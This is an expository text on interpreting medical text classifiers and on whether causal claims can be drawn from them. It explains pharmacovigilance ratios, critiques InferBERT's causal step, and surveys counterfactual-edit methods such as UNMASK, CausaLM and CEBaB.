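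None of these coding studies changes a drug name and reports which codes the model then assigns. The evidence that clinical classifiers use drugs as stand-ins for diagnoses is therefore mostly high attribution scores, such as those for "pitocin", and indirect results from notes written after the diagnosis.

### When a drug name is good evidence

Whether such a stand-in is a fault depends on the task. Suppose the hospital in the running example wants to code diabetes, and its classifier reports the disease whenever a note contains "metformin" or "diabetes". It finds 1,840 of the 2,000 patients with diabetes (92%), with no false positives. The drug name is legitimate evidence because the hospital wants to know what its doctors have already diagnosed. In practice, someone should still check the result, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome.

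Now suppose the hospital wants to use the same classifier for early detection. The patients it hopes to find have undiagnosed diabetes, so no doctor has prescribed metformin for it or written "diabetes" in their notes. The classifier finds none of them, although it would still detect 92% of cases in a test on old notes. A high score for "metformin" was reassuring in the coding task, but here it is a warning that the classifier may miss undiagnosed patients. The hospital can avoid the problem by training and testing only on notes from before the diagnosis.

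Even when a word appears in a patient's notes before the diagnosis, its attribution score is not a guide to treatment. A note may mention metformin years before the patient develops retinopathy, so a classifier could legitimately use the word to prioritize patients for eye exams, but the word's score would not be a reason to stop the drug.

Some labels depend on the text itself, so a word can be evidence for them almost by definition. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that judges whether published medical studies used rigorous methods. SHAP and integrated gradients both gave high scores to words such as "randomized" and "blind", which describe methods that make a trial more reliable. Masking words in the order of their scores changed the predictions in the expected direction.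 However, the SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated only moderately, at 0.37.

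## Can a classifier of drug-safety reports tell which drug did the harm?

A hospital can treat "metformin" as evidence of diabetes without asking what the drug does to the patient, but drug regulators need to know a drug's effects. They collect reports of suspected side effects, many of which name several drugs, and try to work out which drug, if any, caused the harm. A classifier trained on these reports can learn which drugs are associated with which harms. Some researchers have also tried to extract causes from such classifiers, using a step they call do-calculus.

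### Spontaneous reports

Clinical trials often miss rare or delayed side effects because they include too few patients and have strict entry rules (Ferreira-da-Silva, Cruz-Correia and Ribeiro, 2025, *Beyond black boxes*). Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug. In spontaneous reporting, doctors, patients and drug companies send in a report when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stores these reports in a database called FAERS.

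A report can give the patient's age and sex, the dose, the condition the drug was meant to treat, the harmful events and the outcome. It also labels each drug as, for example, a primary suspect, a secondary suspect or concomitant. A concomitant drug is one the patient was taking but the reporter doesn't suspect. Reports name several drugs because patients take several, and the reporter often cannot tell which one caused the harm. One of the 150 sampled reports in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) listed 101 concomitant drugs.

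*Using the Literature to Construct Causal Models for Pharmacovigilance* (Malec, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2018) notes that these databases have no denominator. They include some of the patients who were harmed, but we don't know how many others took the same drug without harm, so we can't calculate a risk from the reports alone.

### PRR and ROR

Analysts get around the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. For one drug and one event, they count four kinds:

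| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that name the drug | a | b |
| Reports that do not | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of the reports in the two rows, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

If the drug and the event are unrelated in the reports, both ratios are 1. *InferBERT* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard cut-offs for a warning signal. The PRR must be at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. For the ROR, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed 1. A third measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), is a similar ratio with a Bayesian adjustment that makes it more conservative when there are few reports. These are called disproportionality measures,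 and web tools such as *OpenVigil FDA* (Böhm, von Hehn and colleagues, 2016) compute them from FDA data.

### A harmless drug that travels with a harmful one

Suppose drug A raises the risk of some harm from 1% to 10%, and drug B does nothing. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 take A. Doctors often prescribe the two together, so 80% of the patients on A also take B, compared with 10% of the other 9,000. (These figures are invented.)

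| Drugs taken | Patients | Harmed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| A only | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| B only | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| neither | 8,100 | 81 | 1% |

Of the 1,700 patients who take B, 89 (5.2%) come to harm. Of the 8,300 who do not, 101 (1.2%) come to harm. B therefore appears to multiply the risk by 4.3. However, the risk is 10% among patients who take A and 1% among those who do not, whether or not they also take B, so the ratio within each group is 1.

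The same error occurs with reports. Suppose each harmed patient produces one report, and 10% of the patients in every row produce a report about an unrelated rash. B appears in 89 reports of the harm and 170 of the rash, and is missing from 101 reports of the harm and 830 of the rash. Its PRR is (89/259)/(101/931) ≈ 3.2 and its ROR is (89 × 830)/(170 × 101) ≈ 4.3. Both are well above their cut-offs, although B is harmless. Both ratios are again exactly 1 when calculated separately for the reports that list A and those that don't.

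A classifier that uses both drug names can do better than these ratios. The best possible one outputs 0.50 for reports that mention A and 0.09 for reports that don't, whether or not they mention B. Deleting "B" never changes the output, so B's leave-one-out score is 0.

This works only if the reports are complete. If reporters leave A out of half the reports that should name it, 27% of the reports that name only B concern the harm, compared with 10% of those that name neither drug. The best classifier then raises its output when a report contains "B", for the same reason that "metformin" raised it when a note didn't mention diabetes.

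### A blood thinner that seems to prevent bleeding

Real reports can make a harmful drug look protective. Barus, Schiro and colleagues (2026), in *Applying machine learning to pharmacovigilance data*, used 1,045 French reports about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause bleeding. They trained XGBoost on fields from the reports to distinguish bleeding in the stomach or gut from reactions without bleeding, and explained the model with SHAP. The model was moderately accurate, at 68%.

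The highest-ranked features were age, earlier conditions that raise the risk of bleeding, drugs that stop platelets from clumping, and a history of kidney trouble. Most of these are known risk factors. But taking a second anticoagulant (a drug against clotting) lowered the predicted chance of bleeding, when taking two together should raise the risk.

Bleeding appeared in 39% of the reports that named another anticoagulant (53 of 136) and in 59% of the others (538 of 909). Barus and colleagues explain that many of the reports without bleeding described patients who were moving between heparin and warfarin, or who switched anticoagulants because of a persistent reaction or a skin problem. These reports named a second drug because of the switch.

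Lower doses of warfarin also tended to raise the prediction. Doctors adjust the dose to how each patient's blood clots, so a higher dose does not necessarily mean a higher risk. Barus and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect associations with the reporting of a bleed and should not be read as causes. They add that the reports without bleeding are not true controls, because each describes another suspected reaction.

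### How InferBERT works

Wang and colleagues, several of them at the FDA's toxicology research centre, designed InferBERT to go beyond association. They applied it to two sets of FAERS reports, one on painkillers and acute liver failure and the other on deaths among people taking tramadol, an opioid painkiller.

The software first turns each report into a sentence with a fixed pattern: a patient of a given sex and age takes a drug for a condition, which causes certain events and leads to an outcome. The sentence leaves out whatever the model has to predict, which is the event "acute liver failure" for the liver reports and the outcome "death" for the tramadol reports.

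Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model with about 11 million parameters, to predict the missing item. It was right for 78% of the liver reports and 95% of the tramadol reports. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right for about 58% and 64%, respectively.

The last step is meant to find causes. For each term t, such as a drug name or an age group, the software sorts the model's predictions into two sets:

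L₁ = {predictions for the reports that contain t}

L₂ = {predictions for the reports that do not contain t}

The method labels t a cause if the average of L₁ is significantly higher than the average of L₂ in a one-tailed z-test. The paper calls this do-calculus and describes L₁ as the result of "DO" and L₂ as the result of "NOT DO".

### Why this is not an intervention

Wang and colleagues write that InferBERT changes the clinical features counterfactually, but their equations only sort existing reports by whether they contain the term, which is conditioning on t rather than setting it from outside. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules that use a causal diagram to turn an expression containing do( ) into one that can be estimated from observational data. InferBERT has no causal diagram, so the rules cannot be applied.

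We can also calculate what the step returns. If the classifier's predictions are right on average, the average prediction for the reports that contain t equals the share of those reports that describe the event:

average of L₁ = P(event | t), average of L₂ = P(event | no t)

The PRR divides the first of these shares by the second. InferBERT therefore compares the same two numbers as the PRR but uses a different significance test.

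In the co-prescription example, the best classifier ignores B when the reports are complete. But 160 of the 259 reports that name B also name A, so the average prediction is 0.34 for reports that name B and 0.11 for the rest. The z-score for this difference is about 19, and anything above 1.64 counts as significant, so InferBERT would declare B a cause even though its own classifier ignores it.

A real intervention on either the reports or the patients would have shown that drug B did not cause the harm. Adding "B" to every report and rerunning the classifier would leave the predictions unchanged. For the patients, the adjustment formula gives P(harm | do(B)) = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, and the same value for do(no B).

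### Death as a cause of liver failure

The results that Wang and colleagues published include these terms, which they call root causes:

| Reports | Term | Average prediction with the term | Average without it | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | acetaminophen as primary suspect | 0.84 | 0.33 | 154 |
| Liver | death | 0.68 | 0.30 | 119 |
| Liver | age 18–39 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 36 |
| Liver | female | 0.41 | 0.35 | 17 |
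| Tramadol | completed suicide | 1.00 | 0.28 | 252 |
| Tramadol | "drug abuse" in the dose field | 0.74 | 0.33 | 39 |
| Tramadol | hydrocodone as primary suspect | 0.91 | 0.36 | 24 |
| Tramadol | male | 0.37 | 0.34 | 3.6 |

Acute liver failure kills many patients, so reports that mention death are more likely to concern it. Death cannot cause the liver failure that came before it, but the comparison finds only an association and does not show which event caused the other.

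"Completed suicide" has a different problem. The term already means that the patient died, so a classifier can predict death from it without any medical information. Wang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as suggesting that suicide was the leading cause of tramadol-related death. Many of these patients may have died by suicide, but the result doesn't show whether tramadol contributed to the suicides.

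The z-scores also depend on both the size of a difference and the number of reports behind it. Hydrocodone, another opioid, has a larger gap between its two averages than "drug abuse" does, but a lower z-score. With tens of thousands of reports, even a gap of three percentage points between men and other patients counts as a cause.

The table fits the argument that InferBERT nearly reproduces the PRR. Among the liver terms listed, only acetaminophen and death have a ratio above 2, the PRR cut-off. When Wang and colleagues computed the PRR on the liver reports, it flagged two terms, presumably the same two.

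### Which reports the comparison leaves out

Wang and colleagues found the liver reports by searching for those that listed a painkiller and a disorder from at least one of three groups: acute liver failure and related conditions, fibrosis and cirrhosis, or jaundice and blocked bile flow. After cleaning, 15,224 reports mentioned acute liver failure. The other 21,437 served as the comparison group, although those patients had liver disorders too.

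The model therefore learned what distinguishes acute liver failure from other liver trouble. If a drug tripled the risk of acute liver failure and of every other disorder in the query, the share of its reports that concern acute liver failure would be the same as for a harmless drug, and InferBERT would miss the danger. A drug that caused only jaundice would appear to protect against acute liver failure. The covid-19 app had the same selection problem, which made exercise seem to raise the risk of infection.

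Every report in the tramadol data names tramadol as a suspect. The analysis can show which of these reports tend to involve a death, but not whether tramadol makes death more likely, because there are no reports without tramadol to compare them with.

### The case for InferBERT

Wang and colleagues defend the method mainly by pointing out that its results agree with medical knowledge. Acetaminophen is a well-established cause of liver failure and accounts for more than half of the overdose-related cases in the United States. Other research found that liver failure from acetaminophen is more common and more severe in women, which matches the result for sex. Tramadol carries an official warning against prescribing it to suicidal patients.

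This agreement is weak evidence that the method finds causes. A drug that causes many cases of liver failure will also correlate with liver failure, so a purely correlational method should find it too, and the older measures also ranked acetaminophen highly. The method failed the harder test of rejecting things that correlate with harm without causing it, because it accepted "death".

They also stress that the results are stable. When they repeated the training three times, on average 82% of the liver terms and 96% of the tramadol terms appeared in all three runs. But a confounded correlation would be just as stable, because it is in the data in every run.

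InferBERT also flagged more terms than the older methods. In the liver reports it flagged 43, compared with 23 for the ROR, two for the PRR and none for the EBGM. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model may be better at uncovering hidden relationships. The extra terms could equally be false alarms, because a z-test on so many predictions picks up very small differences.

One part of the method comes closer to adjusting for confounders. After finding the strongest term, the software looks for further terms only in the reports that contain it, to build what the paper calls a causal tree. In the co-prescription example, this would compare reports with and without B among those that name A, and B would no longer look like a cause. But the software chooses the first term by its z-score without checking whether it is a confounder, and it doesn't remove false causes from the original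 list. In the tramadol data the tree ended at "completed suicide", probably because the model gave nearly all the reports containing that term a prediction close to 1, which left no variation for further terms to explain.

Nobody seems to have published a critique of InferBERT's do-calculus step. Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues warn that SHAP and LIME do not show causation, and give the example of a model that links drug A to a harm caused by a co-prescribed drug B. Yet they praise InferBERT as a proof of concept for causal reasoning, and write that its accuracies of 78% and 95% measure how well it identifies the cases "truly caused by the drug". Nobody had labelled the reports by cause, so the figures actually measure how well the classifier predicts whether a report contains the term "acute liver failure" or "death".

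### Does a better classifier find better causes?

In *Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers-like large language models in patient safety*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced ALBERT with seven other language models. On the two sets of FAERS reports, the models were about equally accurate and picked out mostly the same causes. We would expect this if the method mostly recovers proportions already in the reports.

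The same study also used LiverTox, an online reference work about drugs and liver injury. Two of the models, RoBERTa and DILI-BERT, reached 91% accuracy on it, but an expert judged only 20% of RoBERTa's causal terms relevant to liver injury, compared with 95% of DILI-BERT's. The causes of liver injury don't depend on the choice of language model. If both models' predictions were right on average for every term, their averages would match, so the disagreement must come at least partly from prediction errors.

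Kiss, Molontay and Pergola (2026) compared classifiers on the FAERS data more carefully in *The Critical Role of Model Selection in Causal Inference*. They added the secondary suspect, concomitant and interacting drugs to the input, and trained each of four classifiers 20 times. The classifiers were ALBERT, XGBoost, BioBERT (trained on biomedical articles) and Med-LLaMA (a medical model with 8 billion parameters).

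To judge the causal terms, they measured the overlap with the terms that the PRR, ROR and EBGM flag. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table shows median results:

| Classifier | Liver: accuracy | Liver: overlap with PRR | Liver: overlap with ROR | Tramadol: accuracy | Tramadol: overlap with PRR | Tramadol: overlap with ROR |
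|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.845 | 0.049 | 0.467 | 0.954 | 0.298 | 0.790 |
| ALBERT | 0.844 | 0.043 | 0.472 | 0.975 | 0.304 | 0.778 |
| BioBERT | 0.928 | 0.052 | 0.430 | 0.990 | 0.317 | 0.777 |
| Med-LLaMA | 0.772 | 0.042 | 0.458 | 0.920 | 0.286 | 0.745 |

BioBERT was clearly the most accurate. Kiss and colleagues conclude that better prediction leads to better causal discovery, because BioBERT also overlapped most with the PRR and the EBGM. Their figures only partly support this. BioBERT overlapped least with the ROR on the liver reports, and XGBoost overlapped most on the tramadol reports.

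The differences in overlap may also be due mostly to the lengths of the lists. In the liver data, every classifier's overlap with the PRR is about six times its overlap with the EBGM. We would see this pattern if each classifier flagged every term that the PRR and the EBGM flag, plus many more. The Jaccard index would then rise whenever a classifier flagged fewer terms, whichever terms it dropped.

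The PRR, ROR and EBGM are measures of association, so agreement with them cannot show that a term is a cause. Kiss and colleagues acknowledge that these signals are not a definitive causal ground truth, and recommend checking the terms against expert review or randomised trials. A better classifier would estimate P(event | t) more accurately, but even the best possible one would lead InferBERT to wrongly identify drug B as a cause in the co-prescription example.

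### Sentences in place of patients

In *DeepCausality*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to free text. They split LiverTox's drug descriptions into 14,361 sentences and labelled a sentence positive if its drug was known or highly likely to injure the liver. They trained BioBERT to predict the labels and used other software to find medical terms in the sentences. As in InferBERT, they then compared the average prediction for sentences with and without each term.

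Of 87 terms, 24 passed the test. Four were drug names and were excluded. Of the remaining 20, 18 (90%) reportedly agreed with a clinical guideline, including tuberculosis, jaundice, cirrhosis and liver failure. But the guideline is for evaluating suspected cases, so it covers symptoms and outcomes as well as causes. Jaundice and liver failure can result from liver injury.

Tuberculosis is probably on the list because two of the four removed drug names, isoniazid and rifampin, are tuberculosis drugs that can damage the liver, and sentences about them mention the disease. The comparison shows which words appear in descriptions of risky drugs, but it involves no patients. Drugs with more sentences also count for more. According to the paper itself, DeepCausality cannot distinguish a confounder from a collider (a common effect of two other things).

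### Finding confounders in the medical literature

Another group of researchers started from the confounders. Malec and colleagues worked with about 2.2 million records of outpatient visits in the Houston area, using software to extract drugs and conditions from the text. To find possible confounders for a drug and a harmful event, they searched SemMedDB, a database of statements that software has extracted from medical articles, for a condition X that fits this pattern:

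the drug treats X, and X causes the event

One result for acarbose, a diabetes drug, and heart attack was "metabolic disorder". Patients take acarbose because they have such a disorder, which can also lead to a heart attack, so acarbose and heart attacks may occur together even if the drug is harmless.

For each drug and event, the software kept up to five conditions that the patient records linked to both. It then built a separate causal model for each combination of these conditions, which gives 31 models for five conditions. The drug's score was the fraction of models in which an arrow from the drug to the event remained, so 7 of 31 gave 0.23.

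The scores were tested on 399 drug-event pairs that experts had already sorted into real and unsupported side effects. The measure was the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random real pair above a random unsupported one, which is 0.5 for random ranking. The causal models raised the AUROC by about 0.07 compared with logistic regression without confounders, but barely improved it for heart attack and liver injury, where the unadjusted scores were close to chance.

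*Using computable knowledge mined from the literature to elucidate confounders* (Malec, 2020) reports a larger gain from a simpler approach. Logistic regression with ten confounders from the literature reached an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.507 for a chi-squared test of association. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so raw co-occurrence in the notes gave almost no information about which drugs cause harm.

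The improvement is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals (0.556 to 0.720 and 0.431 to 0.583) overlap slightly, and 0.628 is the best result among several methods. Even if 0.628 is accurate, the method would rank a real side effect below an unsupported one 37% of the time.

### What adjustment cannot fix

The search pattern finds conditions that a drug treats, but not other drugs that patients take with it. Malec and colleagues note that it misses, for example, aspirin as a confounder for bleeding and acetaminophen as a confounder for liver failure. In the co-prescription example, the pattern would return conditions that B treats, but not drug A.

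Adjusting for the right confounder works only to the extent that it is recorded in the reports. If reporters leave A out of half the reports that should name it, splitting the reports by A no longer removes the spurious association between B and the harm. Among the reports that omit A, the ROR for B is still 3.4, because some of those patients took A.

The literature database also contains errors. *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow* (2026), which uses SemMedDB to check causal claims from clinical text, gives the database's F1 score as about 0.5 and does not treat it as ground truth. A wrong entry can lead an analyst to adjust for something the drug causes. This adjustment hides part of the harm, as happened with smoking in the model of covid-19 deaths.

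If doctors always prescribe two drugs together, no adjustment can separate their effects. Adjustment also cannot account for patients missing from the database. A doctor who has just read a warning about a drug may report every suspected case while a colleague reports none, and the reports don't show how many cases went unreported.

### Judging one report at a time

A single report sometimes contains better causal evidence than a count of many reports, because it may record what happened when the patient stopped the drug and started it again. The Naranjo scale, a widely used checklist, has ten questions about a case, including whether the event came after the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped taking it, whether it returned when the patient resumed, and whether something else could have caused it. Each answer is scored, and the total determines whether the drug is rated a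 doubtful, possible, probable or definite cause.

Heckmann and colleagues used small medical language models to apply this scale to their 150 reports and compared the answers with those of two experts. The best model agreed with the experts' final rating in about 63% of cases. But most of the reports were rated "possible", so a model that always gave this answer would also have agreed with the experts more than half the time.

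The models did well on questions that the report usually lacked the information to answer, such as what happened when the patient took a placebo. They did much worse on whether something else, such as a co-prescribed drug, could have caused the event. They also tended to give firm answers where the experts wrote "unknown". Heckmann and colleagues chose the models in January 2025, and none had more than 8 billion parameters, so current models may do considerably better.

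## How can a causal claim about a word or a condition be tested?

A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing a rash can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. Similarly, we can test whether a word affects a classifier's output by removing the word from a note and seeing whether the output changes. Both tests are interventions, but the second changes a document rather than a patient's treatment, so it tests what affects the classifier's output, not what affects the patient.

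### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to a text that removes or alters one feature and keeps the rest. Deleting a single token, as leave-one-out does, is the crudest version, and it often leaves a text that nobody would write. If we delete only the drug's name from "continue metformin 500 mg twice daily with meals", the dose and timing still imply a drug, so a careful editor would remove the whole instruction.

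As with attribution scores, a general claim requires evidence from many notes. In the running example, 1,600 notes contain "metformin". Removing the word lowers the output by 0.2745 in the 640 notes that don't mention diabetes and has no effect in the other 960. The average change of −0.11 describes neither group, so it helps to report them separately.

### How UNMASK tests for shortcuts

*UNMASK* automates this kind of test. Its main experiments concern models that read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has five steps:

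1. The researchers showed GPT-4o small batches of training examples without their labels and asked it for superficial patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a line of code that returns true or false for any example. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of 625 candidates remained.
2. They tested whether each pattern went together with a label in 70% of the examples, correcting for the number of tests, and repeated the test on the other 30%. A pattern had to multiply the odds of the label by at least 1.5 both times. They kept the ten best.
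3. They checked that the trained model predicted the associated label too often when the pattern was present but the correct label was a different one.
4. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the label still held.
5. They compared the model's probability for the associated label before and after each edit.

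The last step uses the difference

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

The researchers counted a pattern as exploited if the average Δp was below −0.03 and a paired t-test was significant at the 1% level. The test compares each text with its own edited version, so differences between texts, such as topic, cancel out.

These are five of the ten patterns:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
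|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence contains a negation | contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Is" or "there" in the first, "no" in the second | contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

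BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, and each model exploited the same patterns in all three training runs. The two models differed even though they learned from the same data, so a correlation in the data does not establish that a model uses it.

The pattern that neither model was found to exploit had the highest odds ratio, which the researchers take as a sign that a model may not use even a strong correlation. The evidence for this is weak, because only 27 pairs were available for the pattern. The researchers calculate that a sample this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. The pattern's average drop of 7.4 points was also larger than those of two patterns that did count as exploited.

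They also ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews, where nearly all the patterns it found were lists of words such as "excellent" or "stupid". Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other had enough examples to test. BERT exploited none of them, and the average change was below one percentage point. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so removing "stupid" meant expressing the same dislike in other words. The result shows that BERT can classify the reviews without these particular words, but deleting "stupid" without a replacement might well have changed the prediction.

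### What else an edit changes

GPT-4o has to rephrase one of two sentences to remove the words they share, which may also change that sentence's length and style. Any of these changes could lower the probability, and *UNMASK* acknowledges that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed. One possible check is to make equally large edits that leave the pattern in place and measure how much the output changes.

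When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each one contributes. In the running example, if we remove both "metformin" and "diabetes" wherever they appear together and credit the whole drop to "metformin", we get an average effect of −0.2745 instead of −0.11.

The procedure also relies on a language model to judge meaning. On examples chosen because people disagree about them, Qwen3-32B matched the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. In a typical error, "never" became "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a sentence pair with no clear relation. A good model should then change its answer, but the test would count the change as evidence of a shortcut. For a hospital note, the language model would need enough medical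 knowledge to tell whether removing a drug changes what a doctor should conclude.

Even a perfect edit shows only that the model depends on a pattern, and doesn't show whether that dependence is a mistake. In an experiment with online comments labelled toxic or not, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. Insults often make a comment toxic, so a model should react to them.

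### Genuine and spurious words

In 2020, Zhao Wang and Aron Culotta tried to separate genuine words from spurious ones automatically, using treatment-effect estimates. Such an estimate compares the labels of texts that contain a word, such as "Spielberg", with the labels of similar texts that do not. People marked some words as genuine or spurious, and a classifier learned to sort the rest.

To avoid the human marking, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used attention weights to rank the words that mattered most to a model and compared the rankings across datasets. "Spielberg" may matter for film reviews but not for restaurant reviews, whereas "great" matters for both. "Delicious" would fail this comparison even though it is genuine, so they also replaced each suspicious word with synonyms. In one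 product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction into a positive one, which suggests the model had attached a sentiment to "bread".

These methods suit sentiment, where the words determine the label, but they would mislead us about retinopathy. In the running example, a treatment-effect estimate would make "metformin" look like a cause, because among notes without "diabetes" the disease is far more common when the drug appears. Comparing hospitals wouldn't help, since doctors everywhere prescribe metformin for diabetes. The synonym check could even lead us to reject "diabetes", the real cause, if a hospital's doctors rarely used the synonym and it seldom appeared in the model's training data.

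### Checking a chatbot's stated reasons

A chatbot can tell us which facts influenced its answer, but its explanation may be wrong. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) checked such explanations against the effects of editing the questions. They had GPT-4o remove one piece of information at a time, such as a symptom or a test result, from 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients. Three chatbots answered each version 50 times. The researchers measured the effect of each piece of information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers with and without it. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same.

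The correlation between these effects and how often the explanations mentioned each piece of information was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, and with 30 questions the estimates are rough. For Claude, the 90% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.59. One question described a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

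Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when pieces of information are correlated, and suggest removing several at once. This could help when one piece can stand in for another, as with "metformin" and "diabetes" in the running example.

### Making a model forget a concept

Some features, such as an article's political slant, are spread over the whole text, so they can't be tested by deleting a word. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) therefore changes the model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself. In its example, a classifier rates the sentiment of news articles, and articles about a controversial politician contain more negative adjectives. Simply comparing articles with and without such adjectives would mix up the effect of the adjectives with the effect of the politician.

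Their method trains BERT further so that it forgets the adjectives but remembers the politician. It minimises

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ × L_target

The first two terms are the errors on BERT's usual training tasks, which are predicting hidden words and predicting whether one sentence follows another in a document. L_control is the error in recognising the politician, so keeping it low preserves that information. L_target is the error in recognising adjectives. It is subtracted, so training pushes BERT towards a representation from which a small classifier can't recognise adjectives, even though that classifier is still being trained to do so. The number λ sets the strength of this push.

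The researchers then compare the predictions of two classifiers, one using the ordinary representation and the other using the altered one. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the class probabilities, and they average these sums over all texts. If a text's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before forgetting and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 afterwards, its sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The average measures the size of the effect but not its direction.

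For the retinopathy classifier, "metformin" would be the target and "diabetes" the control. Without a control, BERT would probably lose some of its information about diabetes too, and the method would attribute some of the disease's effect to the drug. Someone has to choose the controls from a causal diagram, and Feder and colleagues stress that the estimate depends on that diagram being right. They also say that the outcome they study is the model's prediction rather than a real-world outcome.

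Even with the right controls, a difficulty remains because the second classifier is a new model. Suppose we retrain the best classifier in the running example without the word "metformin". Its output for notes with neither word rises from 0.0255 to about 0.045, because it now groups them with the notes that mention only metformin. This rise can't be the effect of deleting "metformin" from the notes with neither word, since they never contained it.

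### "Chest pain" and 49 diseases

Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, applied this method to medical cases. They turned cases from the DDXPlus dataset into dialogue, trained BERT to forget chest pain, and measured how the predicted probabilities of 49 diseases changed. The probability of bronchitis changed most (0.27), followed by anaemia (0.21), while that of bronchiolitis hardly changed (0.0001).

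There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. For simplicity, Jordan and Shetty used no control concept, although chest pain often comes with other symptoms. The forgetting also looks incomplete. The error in recognising chest pain fell from 0.627 to 0.53 during training, so the small classifier got better at recognising it, but Jordan and Shetty interpreted these figures as showing no improvement.

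They also compared their results with a correlational measure, the difference in average predictions between cases with and without chest pain. For bronchitis, this difference was 0.08, less than a third of the supposed causal effect. Some of that effect may just reflect general disagreement between two separately trained classifiers. They could have checked this with edited versions of the cases.

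Jordan and Shetty suggest that such results could reveal unknown links between symptoms and diseases. A surprising effect might lead a doctor to look for such a link, but it shows at most what the classifier learned, so it is not evidence that the link exists.

### Restaurant reviews with known effects

To find out which concept-level methods work, researchers need texts for which they know the effect on the output. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit changed what the review said about the food, service, noise or ambiance and kept the rest. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Together with the originals, this made 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one. The effect of a change on a model is simply

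effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

People also rated the edited reviews, so Abraham and colleagues could compare BERT with human readers. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars and the human rating by 1.84. The same change to service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98 stars, so service affected BERT's ratings more than the human ones.

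They then tested whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. Most methods, including CausaLM and a version of SHAP for concepts, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the properties the edited one would have, then compares the model's output for that review with its output for the original. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, because it was given the direction in which the concept changed and CausaLM was not. CausaLM can also estimate only the effect of removing a concept, not of changing a review's description of the food from good to bad.

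*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) builds on this benchmark. It points out that we can run a model on any text, but we never observe the true counterfactual version of a given original text. It therefore trains a second model to imitate the first one's behaviour on both original texts and approximate counterfactuals.

### When one change leads to others

Human editors change one thing in a text and leave the rest, but in reality one change often causes others. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes these further changes. It provides a causal model for each of three tasks: detecting a disease, screening job applicants and predicting violence against nurses. In the job applications, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. Software draws values for all of these, and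 GPT-4o writes a text that fits them.

To create a counterfactual, the software changes one value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same random settings, outline and background details. An applicant whose gender changes may therefore also have a different education. The benchmark scores methods by, among other things, how often they put the effects of two changes in the right order:

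| Method | Correct order, all three tasks | Correct order, disease task |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar real text, using a model trained for the task | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ask a language model to write the edited text | 0.49 | 0.36 |

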